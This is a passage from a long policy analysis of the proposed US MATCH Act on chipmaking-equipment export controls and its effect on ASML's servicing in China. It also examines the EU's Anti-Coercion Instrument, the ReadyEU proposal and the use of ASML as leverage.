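Congress may soon take much of this discretion away from the Dutch government. The MATCH Act would give US allies a few months to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China, then apply American law to companies in any allied country that had not. The version introduced in April 2026 would have stopped ASML from servicing its machines at most factories in China. Later House versions require a licence for servicing but do not clearly oblige officials to refuse one.

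The bill came partly from impatience with the executive branch. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that BIS updated its chip controls every year under President Biden, starting in October 2022, but made no substantive updates after December 2024. Supporters also think that restrictions on named companies are too easy to escape. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, argues that Chinese buyers evade them through front companies and corporate restructuring. A countrywide rule would make these tactics pointless because it would apply to every company in China.

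### Machines, factories and a deadline

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill on 2 April with co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers any chipmaking machine or component that China cannot produce in high volume and to the standard of the market leader. It names some machines outright:

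- all immersion DUV scanners, whatever their overlay
- tools that make vertical connections through silicon, which manufacturers use to stack memory chips
- cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures
- machines that deposit cobalt

The Dutch rules cover immersion scanners only if their overlay is 2.40 nanometres or less, so the American list would also cover older, less precise models.

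The bill would bar covered machines from every factory in China except existing ones owned by foreign companies. Samsung could therefore keep buying tools for its Xi'an plant but could not equip a new one in China. The bill would also block nearly all items made with American technology from reaching certain factories, including items that are not on the list of covered machines. These factories include Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, every plant belonging to SMIC, CXMT, Yangtze Memory, Huawei or Hua Hong, and the factories of Chinese toolmakers. The April text also covers companies that have a joint research agreement with one of these firms.

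Officials would have 60 days to list the machines and factories, and would start negotiating with allies at once. After 150 days, they would have to certify that every allied country making such equipment had adopted equivalent controls, or tell Congress which countries had not. The United States would then extend its own controls to equipment exported from those countries.

The penalty is a broader form of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. It would cover a foreign machine with any American content, whereas the usual threshold for exports to China is 25 percent. It would also cover a machine that contains a chip presumably designed or made with American tools, as any modern scanner does. Officials could instead restrict the use of American components, for example by forbidding ASML's San Diego subsidiary to supply lasers for scanners bound for China.

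### Three versions of the servicing rule

All the versions define servicing broadly. In the House texts, it includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and passing on good maintenance practice. The versions differ on how to handle licence applications for these services.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April. A week later, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Baumgartner proposed replacing the text of his own bill with the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

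| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Allied policy on exports to covered factories | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Policy on servicing at covered factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with no clear presumption |
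| Judging the allies | One certification for all of them | A separate certification for each country | One certification for all of them |

A policy of denial is stricter than a presumption of denial because it does not provide for applicants to show special reasons for approval. The two original bills would therefore have effectively banned servicing. The Senate bill is less strict in other respects. It describes a negotiated agreement as the best way to align controls. Before the United States could act against a country, officials would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would materially harm national security.

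The House substitute defines countrywide controls as a presumption of denial for exports "and licensing requirements for servicing", which suggests that its drafters meant to let officials approve repairs. But under a separate clause, officials would certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase could refer to the presumption of denial for exports in the preceding clause, or it could mean that the United States and its allies must treat servicing applications alike. The definition is better evidence of the drafters' intention, but an administration that wanted to refuse servicing could rely on the certification clause.

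The supply of parts may matter more than either clause. The definition of servicing covers repair work but does not mention supplying parts, and a spare part shipped to China is an export. Under the House substitute, an ASML engineer might get permission to visit a Chinese factory but still be unable to bring a replacement laser module. Software updates are harder to classify because the definition of servicing includes them, but American export rules also treat software as an item that a company exports.

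The substitute also provides that it must not be read as directing officials to impose controls unilaterally if an ally's controls would not have "the same practical effect". This provision was probably meant to protect American toolmakers from losing sales to foreign competitors, but an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could cite it as a reason to do nothing.

In June, Baumgartner proposed attaching the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the 240 days, the bare licence requirement for servicing and the ambiguous clause. It also requires officials to consult allies when they list machines and factories, and lets them send some certifications and reports to Congress in confidence.

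### The December text

Reports from early December 2026 seem to conflict about whether Congress will pass the bill this year. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on the morning of 8 December, quotes Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator who thought the proposal was too broad and might have to wait for amendments. The defence bill that the US House of Representatives released is stamped 5:30 that afternoon, and Shepardson and Freifeld confirm that it includes the MATCH Act, so Gallego's forecast was out of date within a day, at least for the House text. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) explains that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the week before to let the chip bills into the package.

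The act is not yet law, since both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports, mentions fears that Congress could tie the bill to a temporary budget measure, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

The servicing rule in the December text is less certain. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the act was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now. He was describing sales, not servicing. Techkoll, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the text presses allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese chip factories. That could mean either a policy of denial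 or the weaker arrangement in the June amendment. Some news reports still call the act a ban on servicing, based on what its Senate sponsors said about the April version.

If the president signed the bill on 31 December and it still had the 240-day deadline, allies would have until 28 August 2027. A 60-day extension would give them until late October.

### How soon would the scanners fail?

Supporters of a servicing ban expect quick results. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), two Washington think tanks, both say that ASML's machines need servicing by the company about every six months. CNAS also expects that a cut-off would degrade China's fleet within a year. The two six-month figures may come from a single source, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

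The six-month figure is also ambiguous. If it is the usual interval between planned visits, missing one would not stop a scanner, and local engineers can do much of the cleaning and adjustment anyway. If it is the longest a scanner can work before some part wears out, the threat is much more serious.

The laser offers a rough check. The lasers on modern immersion scanners fire about 6,000 times a second while exposing a wafer. If a busy scanner spends 30 percent of the year exposing wafers, then:

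pulses per year = 6,000 × 31.5 million seconds × 0.3 ≈ 57 billion

A laser's discharge chamber typically lasts for tens of billions of pulses, so a heavily used scanner needs a new chamber roughly every year. This supports CNAS's forecast for a factory with no spares, but it is weaker evidence for a factory that has stocked up or can repair old chambers by replacing their worn electrodes and dirty windows.

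Critics of the ban expect Chinese companies to adapt. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has said that others would take over the servicing. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but ChinaTalk also points to local engineers and substitute parts. A ban would remove ASML from China, but the Chinese engineers it has trained could do the same work for SMIC or a new repair company, and American law would be hard to enforce against them.

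Parts are harder for Chinese firms to replace than service staff. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, makes lasers that compete with those from ASML's subsidiary, which is one reason the bill depends on cooperation from Japan as well as the Netherlands. If both countries stopped supplying them, Chinese firms would have to make or refurbish laser chambers themselves. They would also need lenses, sensors and precise wafer stages, though these fail much less often. Apparently for this reason, the House substitute asks officials to consider controls on deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers as components.

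An anonymous lithography engineer has raised a different objection, that withdrawing service would give China data about the machines and their designs. Chinese factories already have the scanners, but the risk of losing ASML's support helps discourage them from taking modules apart. A ban would remove that risk. Engineers who had to keep a machine running without ASML's help would record how each part behaved and copy what they could. Copying a lens or a stage to within a few nanometres would still be very difficult, so the knowledge would probably help with repairs long before it helped anyone build a competing scanner.

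Yangtze Memory's production lines kept running after American toolmakers left, which counts against predictions of a sudden collapse, but the company kept some support for its lithography machines. Scanners can also lose precision while they continue to run. One that has drifted slightly might be too imprecise for the multi-patterning that 7-nanometre processors require but still make good chips for cars. A servicing ban could therefore reduce China's output of advanced chips well before many scanners stopped.

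### An illustrative fleet of 350 scanners

Suppose that Chinese companies have 350 immersion scanners, a made-up number. Each has ten kinds of critical part, one of each, and suffers an average of λ breakdowns a year that only a replacement part can fix. The breakdowns happen at random and are evenly divided among the ten kinds. If nobody can buy new parts, the earlier formulas for cannibalised machines give the number of scanners running after t years:

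without sharing parts = 350 × e^(−λt)

with full sharing ≈ 350 × e^(−λt/10)

The table shows how many scanners would still run.

| Breakdowns per scanner each year (λ) | Sharing | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 273 | 165 | 100 |
| 0.25 | Full | 341 | 325 | 309 |
| 0.5 | None | 212 | 78 | 29 |
| 0.5 | Full | 333 | 301 | 273 |
| 1 | None | 129 | 17 | 2 |
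| 1 | Full | 317 | 259 | 212 |

Sharing parts matters more than how often scanners break down. With one breakdown per scanner each year, a fleet that shares parts has 259 machines running after three years. A fleet that doesn't share has 165, even if its machines break down a quarter as often. Rival companies with different scanner models would not share fully, but a large company could get much of the benefit by sharing parts among its own machines. The Chinese government could also press rival companies to help.

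The answer is different for parts that wear out on a schedule. If every scanner needed a new laser chamber once a year and the chambers now in use were evenly spread in age, they would have six months left on average, or 175 machine-years across the fleet. Without spares, half the scanners would stop within six months and all of them within a year. Owners could move chambers between machines to run 175 scanners for a year or 35 for five years, but this would not increase the total.

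Keeping all 350 scanners running for five years would take another 1,575 chambers, from stocks, smuggling, refurbishment or new Chinese production. The forecast depends mainly on how many of these chambers are available. If none are, CNAS's one-year estimate is about right, however well the companies share their other parts. If Chinese workshops can refurbish chambers, the scanners' lifespan would instead be limited by other parts, which fail more slowly and at random, and most of the fleet could last for years.

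The bill's 240-day deadline, plus a possible extension, would give Chinese buyers up to ten months to stock up, unless allied governments limited sales in the meantime. An extension would require officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. The United States has restricted the supply of American parts to advanced Chinese factories since 2022, so some owners may have had years to arrange other supplies. Advanced output therefore seems more likely to fall over one to three years than to collapse in the first year.

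The calculation also suggests that the softened House wording would matter less if laser chambers are the limiting part. Most of the damage would then come from the presumption of denial for exports, and letting ASML's engineers visit would not prevent it.

### Allied and Chinese reactions

The Dutch government has campaigned openly against the bill. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma planned to lobby in Washington on 9 and 10 December. The government mainly objects that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies may export to China. European governments made a similar argument about their own companies when Reagan extended his pipeline sanctions in 1982.

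The Netherlands already comes close to satisfying the House substitute's servicing provisions, although its licences do not cover a local engineer using parts already in China. The gap is larger on exports, where the Dutch government would have to replace case-by-case decisions with a presumption of denial for new machines and parts.

ASML also opposes the act and fears that it would set off a chain of effects across the chip industry, according to *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (Boero, 2026). Morningstar, an investment research firm cited by ABC News, put €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China at risk, while IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the company could lose up to $9 billion.

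Morningstar added that demand is strong enough for ASML to sell most of the affected machines elsewhere. This weakens predictions of disaster for ASML, but it applies only to new machines. ASML could not replace the income from servicing machines already in China by selling elsewhere, and would lose that income, estimated by subtraction in the previous section at roughly €1.4 billion a year, for as long as the ban lasted.

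The bill could also affect Japan's Nikon, and according to IO+ it could affect two other Japanese companies, Canon and Tokyo Electron. Nikon is the only established maker of immersion scanners besides ASML, so it could take some of ASML's Chinese customers if only the Netherlands adopted the controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore each have a reason to wait for the other, which the common deadline is meant to overcome. The single certification in the House texts reinforces the deadline, because officials could not issue it until every supplier country had acted.

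The European Commission has objected to the bill's method. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them unilaterally. The bill requires consultation, but the allies would negotiate under a threat. The bill's supporters could answer that consultation without a deadline has left gaps in the controls since 2022.

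Beijing denounced the three chip bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could retaliate when its truce with Washington over rare earths runs out on 10 January 2027. The allied deadline would come more than seven months later, so China could delay rare earth licences for Dutch and Japanese companies while their governments were still deciding whether to comply. Those governments would face American penalties for refusing to adopt the controls and Chinese penalties for adopting them.

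### Putting the restriction into law

The bill is a policy of denial toward China, since none of the versions from April to June lets officials lift the controls in response to anything Beijing does. It also uses coercion to get allied governments to adopt equivalent controls, setting a deadline and exempting those that meet it from the penalty.

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that writing the penalty into law makes the threat believable. An ally might expect a president to back down, as Reagan did after less than five months in 1982. Under the act, officials would have to impose the controls when the deadline passed, so an ally would have less reason to wait. The argument is sound for the original bills but weaker for the House substitute, which gives officials more ways to avoid acting alone.

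The promise of relief is also weaker than the threat. Officials "may" end the American controls on an ally's exports if it complies after the deadline, but they "shall" restore the controls within 60 days if it later relaxes its own rules. A government that missed the deadline could not be sure that complying late would end the controls, which lowers q in the earlier formula. Making both steps compulsory would give allies a stronger reason to comply.

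If the law required a policy of denial for servicing, the president would have less to bargain with in talks with China. BIS imposed its chip software restriction by letter in May 2025 and withdrew it about six weeks later in exchange for progress on magnets. A president bound by the law could not offer to restore ASML's servicing in the same way. The House substitute would leave more room, because officials could approve servicing licences when relations improved and refuse them when relations worsened. Its vague wording on servicing therefore has some diplomatic value, even though it looks like poor drafting.

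Many supporters of the bill want to take that choice away. Lawfare describes the fight over the related AI Overwatch Act as part of a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy. Members who watched the administration restrict the H20 and then license it for a share of the revenue have reason to worry that it would trade away controls on equipment too. A statute would prevent this, and it could even help American negotiators, who could truthfully tell Beijing that they had no power to lift the controls.

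That advantage would last only while China still wanted something else from the talks. If servicing stopped and no concession could restore it, Chinese factories would have strong reasons to strip machines for parts, hire ASML's former engineers and fund their own laser makers. The United States could also no longer threaten to withdraw service in a later crisis, such as one over Taiwan, when it might need that threat most.

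Congress could keep some of this leverage by letting the president suspend the servicing rule for a few months at a time if he certified that China had met a stated condition, such as issuing rare earth licences within a fixed period. Lawmakers who distrust the president's judgment would object that he could certify almost anything. Congress could require its own approval for each renewal, but this would make the offer less believable to Beijing.

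## The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 27 December 2023, is a law for resisting the kind of pressure that the MATCH Act would put on the Netherlands. It lets the EU respond to economic threats against itself or a member state with measures ranging from tariffs to export restrictions. The EU has never used it, although politicians have called for its use against both the United States and China. Some analysts think ASML would be Europe's strongest source of leverage in such a dispute.

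### The dispute over Lithuania

In November 2021, Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius called "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei". China saw this as a step towards treating Taiwan as a country. Within weeks, Lithuania disappeared from China's electronic customs system, so Lithuanian exporters could not clear their goods. Chinese officials also reportedly pressed multinational companies, including the German car-parts maker Continental, to stop using Lithuanian components. Beijing denied imposing any sanctions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, later cited Chinese customs figures showing that Lithuania's exports to China fell by 80 percent in the first ten months of 2022.

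China bought only about 1 percent of Lithuania's exports, so the pressure on multinationals threatened to do more damage than the customs block. That pressure also gave companies in Germany a reason to want Lithuania to back down. The EU complained to the World Trade Organization in January 2022 but suspended the case two years later. The Commission had been working on a new law before the dispute, and it published its proposal in December 2021, when the dispute had just shown why such a law might be useful.

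### What counts as coercion

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines economic coercion by its purpose. A country outside the EU engages in it when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or abandon a particular act, and thereby interferes in their "legitimate sovereign choices". Omissions count as measures, and so does the conduct of companies acting on a government's instructions. China could therefore not avoid the definition by keeping its restrictions unofficial, as it did those on Lithuania.

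Officials must also weigh how severe and lasting the measure is, whether the country imposing it has a pattern of such interference, and whether that country first tried in good faith to settle the matter. Acting on a legitimate concern that other countries recognise, such as human rights or international peace, counts in the country's favour.

The definition is hard to apply to export controls because it requires identifying a "particular act". China's rare earth licensing requirements of April 2025 stopped production at European factories, but they applied to every country and were a response to American tariffs, so it is hard to identify anything Beijing wanted the EU to do. The Nexperia dispute fits the definition better, because China blocked the company's exports four days after the Dutch government took control of its major decisions.

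The MATCH Act might qualify too if it became law, since it would use a threat to change Dutch export policy. The United States would answer that it was protecting international security, and the EU would have to decide whether that concern justified the threat.

### From examination to countermeasures

The Commission can start an examination itself or at someone else's request. The Council, where ministers from the member states vote, decides whether there is coercion.

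| Step | Who decides | Usual time limit | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | Commission | 4 months | None |
| Find that it is coercion | Council | 8 weeks, or 10 with a delay | Qualified majority |
| Negotiate, and assess whether to respond | Commission | 6 months, longer if justified | None |
| Adopt countermeasures | Commission, with a committee of member states | None | Qualified majority in the committee |
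| Put them into effect | Commission | 3 months, unless circumstances call for longer | None |

A qualified majority requires 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so four states with more than 35 percent of the population can block a finding of coercion. If the committee that votes on countermeasures has no qualified majority for or against them, the Commission cannot adopt them at that stage, but it can amend its draft or take it to an appeal committee. If the appeal committee also deadlocks, the Commission can adopt the countermeasures under the EU's general rules, although according to the regulation's preamble it should not defy the predominant view among member states.

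If each step took its usual maximum and the committee voted at once, the process would last about 15 months:

4 + 2.3 + 6 + 3 = 15.3 months

By comparison, BIS restricted chip design software by letter in 2025, and China's licence requirement for magnets was closing car factories within two months. The European time limits are all maximums, so governments that agreed could finish much sooner. The Commission can also skip the final warning if the warning would make the countermeasures less effective. If the other country has only made a threat, the countermeasures start when it carries the threat out.

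### Proportionality and relief

Countermeasures must not exceed the injury to the EU, taking into account how serious the coercion is. The Commission must favour measures that are likely to end the coercion and do little harm to European companies, so it must consider whether those companies have other suppliers. It must ask businesses for their views before choosing measures.

The regulation gives no formula for comparing injuries, which would be a problem if the EU restricted chipmaking equipment. Withholding a €1 million spare part could stop a scanner from producing chips worth many times as much. China would presumably count the value of the lost chips, while the EU would count the price of the part. A ban on selling new scanners is easier to value, but its main effect on China would come years later.

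Another clause limits how far the Commission can interfere with licences. The Commission must first consider measures that affect only new applications, and then those that affect pending ones. It can interfere with licences already granted only in exceptional cases. If this clause applies to export licences, as its wording suggests, ASML's existing licences would be among the last things the EU would restrict, and Chinese factories could keep receiving parts until those licences expired.

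The European Union's regulation is unusually clear about when countermeasures must be lifted. The Commission "shall" suspend them while the other country suspends its coercion, and "shall" end them once the coercion is over and that country has repaired any damage as the EU requested. The target can therefore be more confident of relief than an ally that missed the MATCH Act's deadline, although lifting countermeasures normally requires another committee vote. However, the instrument is meant for countering coercion, so the EU could not lawfully use it just to hold back China's chip industry.

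### The permitted measures

An annex lists ten kinds of countermeasure. The chip-related examples in this part are illustrations, not measures that the EU has announced.

Export restrictions can be quotas, licences or other limits, and can cover goods already subject to export control. The EU could start by requiring licences for older "dry" scanners going to China, which currently need none. It could then cap the number of new immersion scanners, and later restrict laser chambers and other parts. The annex's entry on export restrictions refers only to goods, so stopping engineers' visits and remote advice would probably require the separate entry on services. It is not obvious which entry would cover a software update that a customer downloads.

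The EU could restrict the protection or commercial use of intellectual property rights held by the other country's nationals. For example, it could stop Huawei from collecting royalties in Europe on its mobile-network patents, or let European chipmakers use an American company's patents without paying. These measures would take away a foreign company's legal rights in Europe, whereas the limits on Arm's licences to Huawei and Alibaba withhold knowledge from those companies.

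A patent suspension takes effect quickly, but a European chip designer who could legally copy Synopsys's software would still depend on Synopsys for updates and new licence keys. The Commission must also try to avoid harming innovation, and foreign companies might register fewer patents or do less research in Europe if they thought politicians could cancel their rights.

The annex does not list exclusion from EU-funded research. According to the regulation's preamble, the Commission can limit participation in research programmes under other laws, but must coordinate this with its countermeasures so that the total response stays proportionate. It could, for instance, keep American companies out of new EU-funded projects at imec, a Belgian research centre where chipmakers and toolmakers develop future manufacturing processes. Exclusion would take years to affect chip production. Chinese organisations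 would lose less because they can rarely get EU research money as it is. European scientists would also lose research partners.

The other measures mostly restrict access to the European market.

| Measure | Illustration for chips or equipment |
|---|---|
| Customs duties | A tariff on simple Chinese chips |
| Limits on goods in transit or inside the EU | Stopping American AI chips that pass through a European airport |
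| Exclusion from public contracts | Barring Chinese servers from government data centres |
| Services | Restricting American cloud companies that rent out AI chips |
| Foreign investment | Blocking the purchase of a European chip factory |
| Finance | Keeping a foreign toolmaker from raising money in the EU |
| Goods covered by chemicals laws | Restricting sales of Chinese chemicals for chipmaking |
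| Food, animal and plant products | None |

The Commission can apply a measure to a whole sector or to particular companies linked to the other government. A company counts as linked if that government owns more than half of it, gives it special privileges or directs its actions. This would make a Chinese state-owned chipmaker easier to single out than a private American company such as Nvidia.

### Tariff threats and Greenland

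The EU came closest to using the instrument in disputes with the United States. In April 2025, President Trump announced a 20 percent tariff on European goods. He later threatened 50 percent, and then, in July, 30 percent from the start of August. France wanted to prepare the instrument. The EU instead approved ordinary retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and suspended them after accepting a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports.

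It was debatable whether the tariffs met the legal definition of coercion, since Trump mostly complained about the trade balance. His threat of 25 August 2025 came closer to meeting it, because it linked trade measures to specific laws. He said that countries with digital taxes or rules that hurt American technology companies would face extra tariffs and restrictions on American chips unless they repealed those taxes or rules.

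The clearest case came on 17 January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries, six of them in the EU, with tariffs that would last until they reached a deal for the United States to buy Greenland from Denmark. The tariffs would start at 10 percent in February and rise to 25 percent in June. French President Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to activate the instrument. Trump withdrew the threat on 21 January, after talks with the head of NATO.

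The threat lasted four days, while an examination alone can take four months. European unity and talk of retaliation may have influenced Trump, but share prices had also fallen sharply and members of his party had objected. The episode suggests that governments find it easier to discuss using the instrument than to start the process, but it does not show whether the instrument deters anyone.

### Rare earths and the missing majority

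European leaders also considered the instrument when China announced wider rare earth controls in October 2025. Macron urged them to consider using it if talks with Beijing failed, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned that a supply crisis was "on our doorstep". But Euronews (2025) reported the day before the leaders' summit that it was unclear whether they would discuss the instrument there. China then suspended the October controls under its truce with the United States, so the EU got relief without having to decide whether to use the instrument.

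Francesca Ghiretti of RAND Europe argued in a forum published by MERICS, a German research institute on China, that the EU had relied too much on access to its market as a deterrent. A tariff reduces a foreign company's sales over time, while a missing input can stop its factory at once. Her criticism fits the way European politicians usually talk about the instrument, but it applies less to the law itself, which also allows export restrictions.

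The voting rules are a more practical obstacle. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, counted 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The most widespread episode affected seven countries, short of the 15 needed for a finding of coercion, and 12 member states were not involved in any of the episodes. The paper proposes letting the Commission make the finding and leaving governments to vote when countermeasures would impose real costs.

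These figures show how few governments usually have a direct stake, but not how the others would vote. Every member state approved sanctions on Russia, including some with little to gain. Moving the first vote might also only postpone the disagreement, because governments that fear retaliation could still block the countermeasures. The reform would help most where an official finding was enough to change the other country's mind. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, also conclude that the constraint is political rather than technical, but Schaupp also wrote the GTPO paper, so this is not independent support.

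In October 2026, France and Germany proposed a faster way to respond to countries that use trade as a weapon, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). China threatened retaliation the next month, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026).

On 9 December, the Commission proposed a tool called ReadyEU as part of a larger economic security package. Warsaw Business Journal's *EU preparing ReadyEU to implement rapid tariffs, export blocking* (2026) reports that the Commission could act on a serious and imminent threat without proving coercion or damage to European industry. It could restrict exports, impose tariffs and limit the activities of foreign companies' European subsidiaries. According to China Money Network's *EU Targets China Dependencies With New Trade and Economic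 Security Package* (2026), ReadyEU would allow a narrower range of measures than the existing instrument, focusing on trade, investment and public contracts.

ReadyEU would reverse the vote so that the Commission could go ahead unless a qualified majority objected. Opponents would then need at least 15 countries instead of four. It would also remove the need to find a "particular act" behind a restriction such as China's rare earth licences. But that creates a legal difficulty, because the existing instrument lets the EU set aside some of its trade obligations on the grounds that coercion can itself breach international law. If the Commission had not shown coercion, it would need another justification, such as national security, which the EU has often criticised other governments for using too freely.

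The proposal still needs approval, and China Money Network expects national governments to demand more say. ABC News' *EU rolls out economic defenses aimed at China in all but name* (2026) notes that Beijing lost two important EU allies in 2026, when Viktor Orbán lost power in Hungary and Pedro Sánchez's government fell in Spain. These changes may have made the politics easier. Talks have also produced some results without ReadyEU or the older instrument. In October, China agreed to make its rare earth licensing more predictable for Europe, according to GTPO.

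### The proposal to restrict DUV machines

*Escalate to Negotiate* (Gehrke and Oertel, 2025) proposed answering Chinese limits on rare earths with European controls on DUV machines. Gehrke and Oertel, who work at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published the proposal in October 2025, days after China announced its new rules. As the title implies, the aim was to improve Europe's position in talks, so the controls would serve as coercion rather than denial.

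The choice of product makes sense. MERICS thinks ASML's DUV machines were probably what Beijing most wanted when it asked Europe in 2025 to relax its high-tech export restrictions. The institute argues against relaxing them and, like Gehrke and Oertel, favours escalation.

The main weakness is timing. A ban on new scanners would not interrupt Chinese factories' current production, while a European car factory without magnets may have to close within weeks. If both sides imposed their restrictions on the same day, Europe would probably need a settlement before China did. Restricting parts such as laser chambers would act faster than a scanner ban, but still more slowly than a magnet shortage.

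The Dutch government could act faster by revoking ASML's licences under its own regulation. This would avoid the Council vote and the EU's limits on interfering with existing licences. But it would leave the Netherlands to face China's retaliation largely alone, which the Anti-Coercion Instrument was supposed to prevent.

MERICS warns that trading away genuine security controls for economic concessions would set a dangerous precedent. The warning was about relaxing existing controls, but it also applies to new ones. If Europe imposed DUV controls in the name of security and dropped them once it received rare earths, Beijing could reasonably conclude that the older controls were negotiable too. The EU could reduce this risk by openly announcing the new controls as countermeasures and by keeping its refusals to supply military customers out of the negotiations.

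### ASML as leverage

Supporters of using ASML as leverage point to its monopoly on EUV scanners and its dominance in immersion DUV. The key optics come from Zeiss in Germany, so a rival country could not reproduce the machines just by hiring ASML's engineers.

ASML's monopoly gives Europe different leverage over China and the United States. China has never received an EUV scanner, so Europe can threaten to restrict only DUV machines and support for them. American factories use both kinds. Intel, Micron and TSMC's plants in Arizona need ASML's equipment for an expansion that the US government has spent heavily to encourage. But TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan. To interrupt their production, the EU would have to withhold equipment from Taiwan, even though Taiwan had done nothing to Europe and the Anti-Coercion Instrument is for measures against the country responsible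 for the coercion.

ASML's machines contain American components, including EUV light sources made in San Diego, which is a problem for Europe whether the instrument's target is the United States or China. If Europe withheld scanners from American factories, Washington could block exports of those parts to the Netherlands, and ASML could not complete new machines for anyone. If the target were China, Washington could use its control over the same parts to influence what Europe offered in a settlement. Europe has similar leverage because new scanners also need Zeiss's optics, so neither the United States nor Europe could build them alone.

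The Foreign Direct Product Rule matters mainly when Europe is dealing with China, because it lets the United States forbid exports but not force ASML to sell to an American factory. Europe could withhold DUV machines from China without Washington's agreement, but MERICS points out that European governments wanting to relax their controls would soon be constrained by American ones. Europe could therefore offer China little more than to resume sales that Europe itself had stopped. If the MATCH Act passes in a strict form, Europe could lose even that option, because most of the sales it might threaten to stop would already be illegal.

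National control of export licences weakens the threat against both countries, because EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Anti-Coercion Instrument gives the Commission a legal basis for restricting exports across the EU, and the Netherlands alone could not outvote the other members. But a ban would be hard to enforce against the Dutch government's wishes, because Dutch customs officers would have to stop the shipments. ASML's customers would also learn that they could lose their supplies over a dispute they had no part in, which would encourage them to support any competitor.

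Both targets could also escalate further. China could slow rare earth licences again or block more of the simple chips that European carmakers buy. The United States has more options, since the EU relies heavily on it for technology services and chips, including Nvidia's, according to ABC News, and most EU members depend on American military protection. The threat to withhold scanners is therefore more believable against China, even though American factories use more advanced ASML machines. Against the United States, the threat would be most useful as a response to one of similar size, such as a cut-off of AI chips, where Europe would already be suffering much of the harm it feared.
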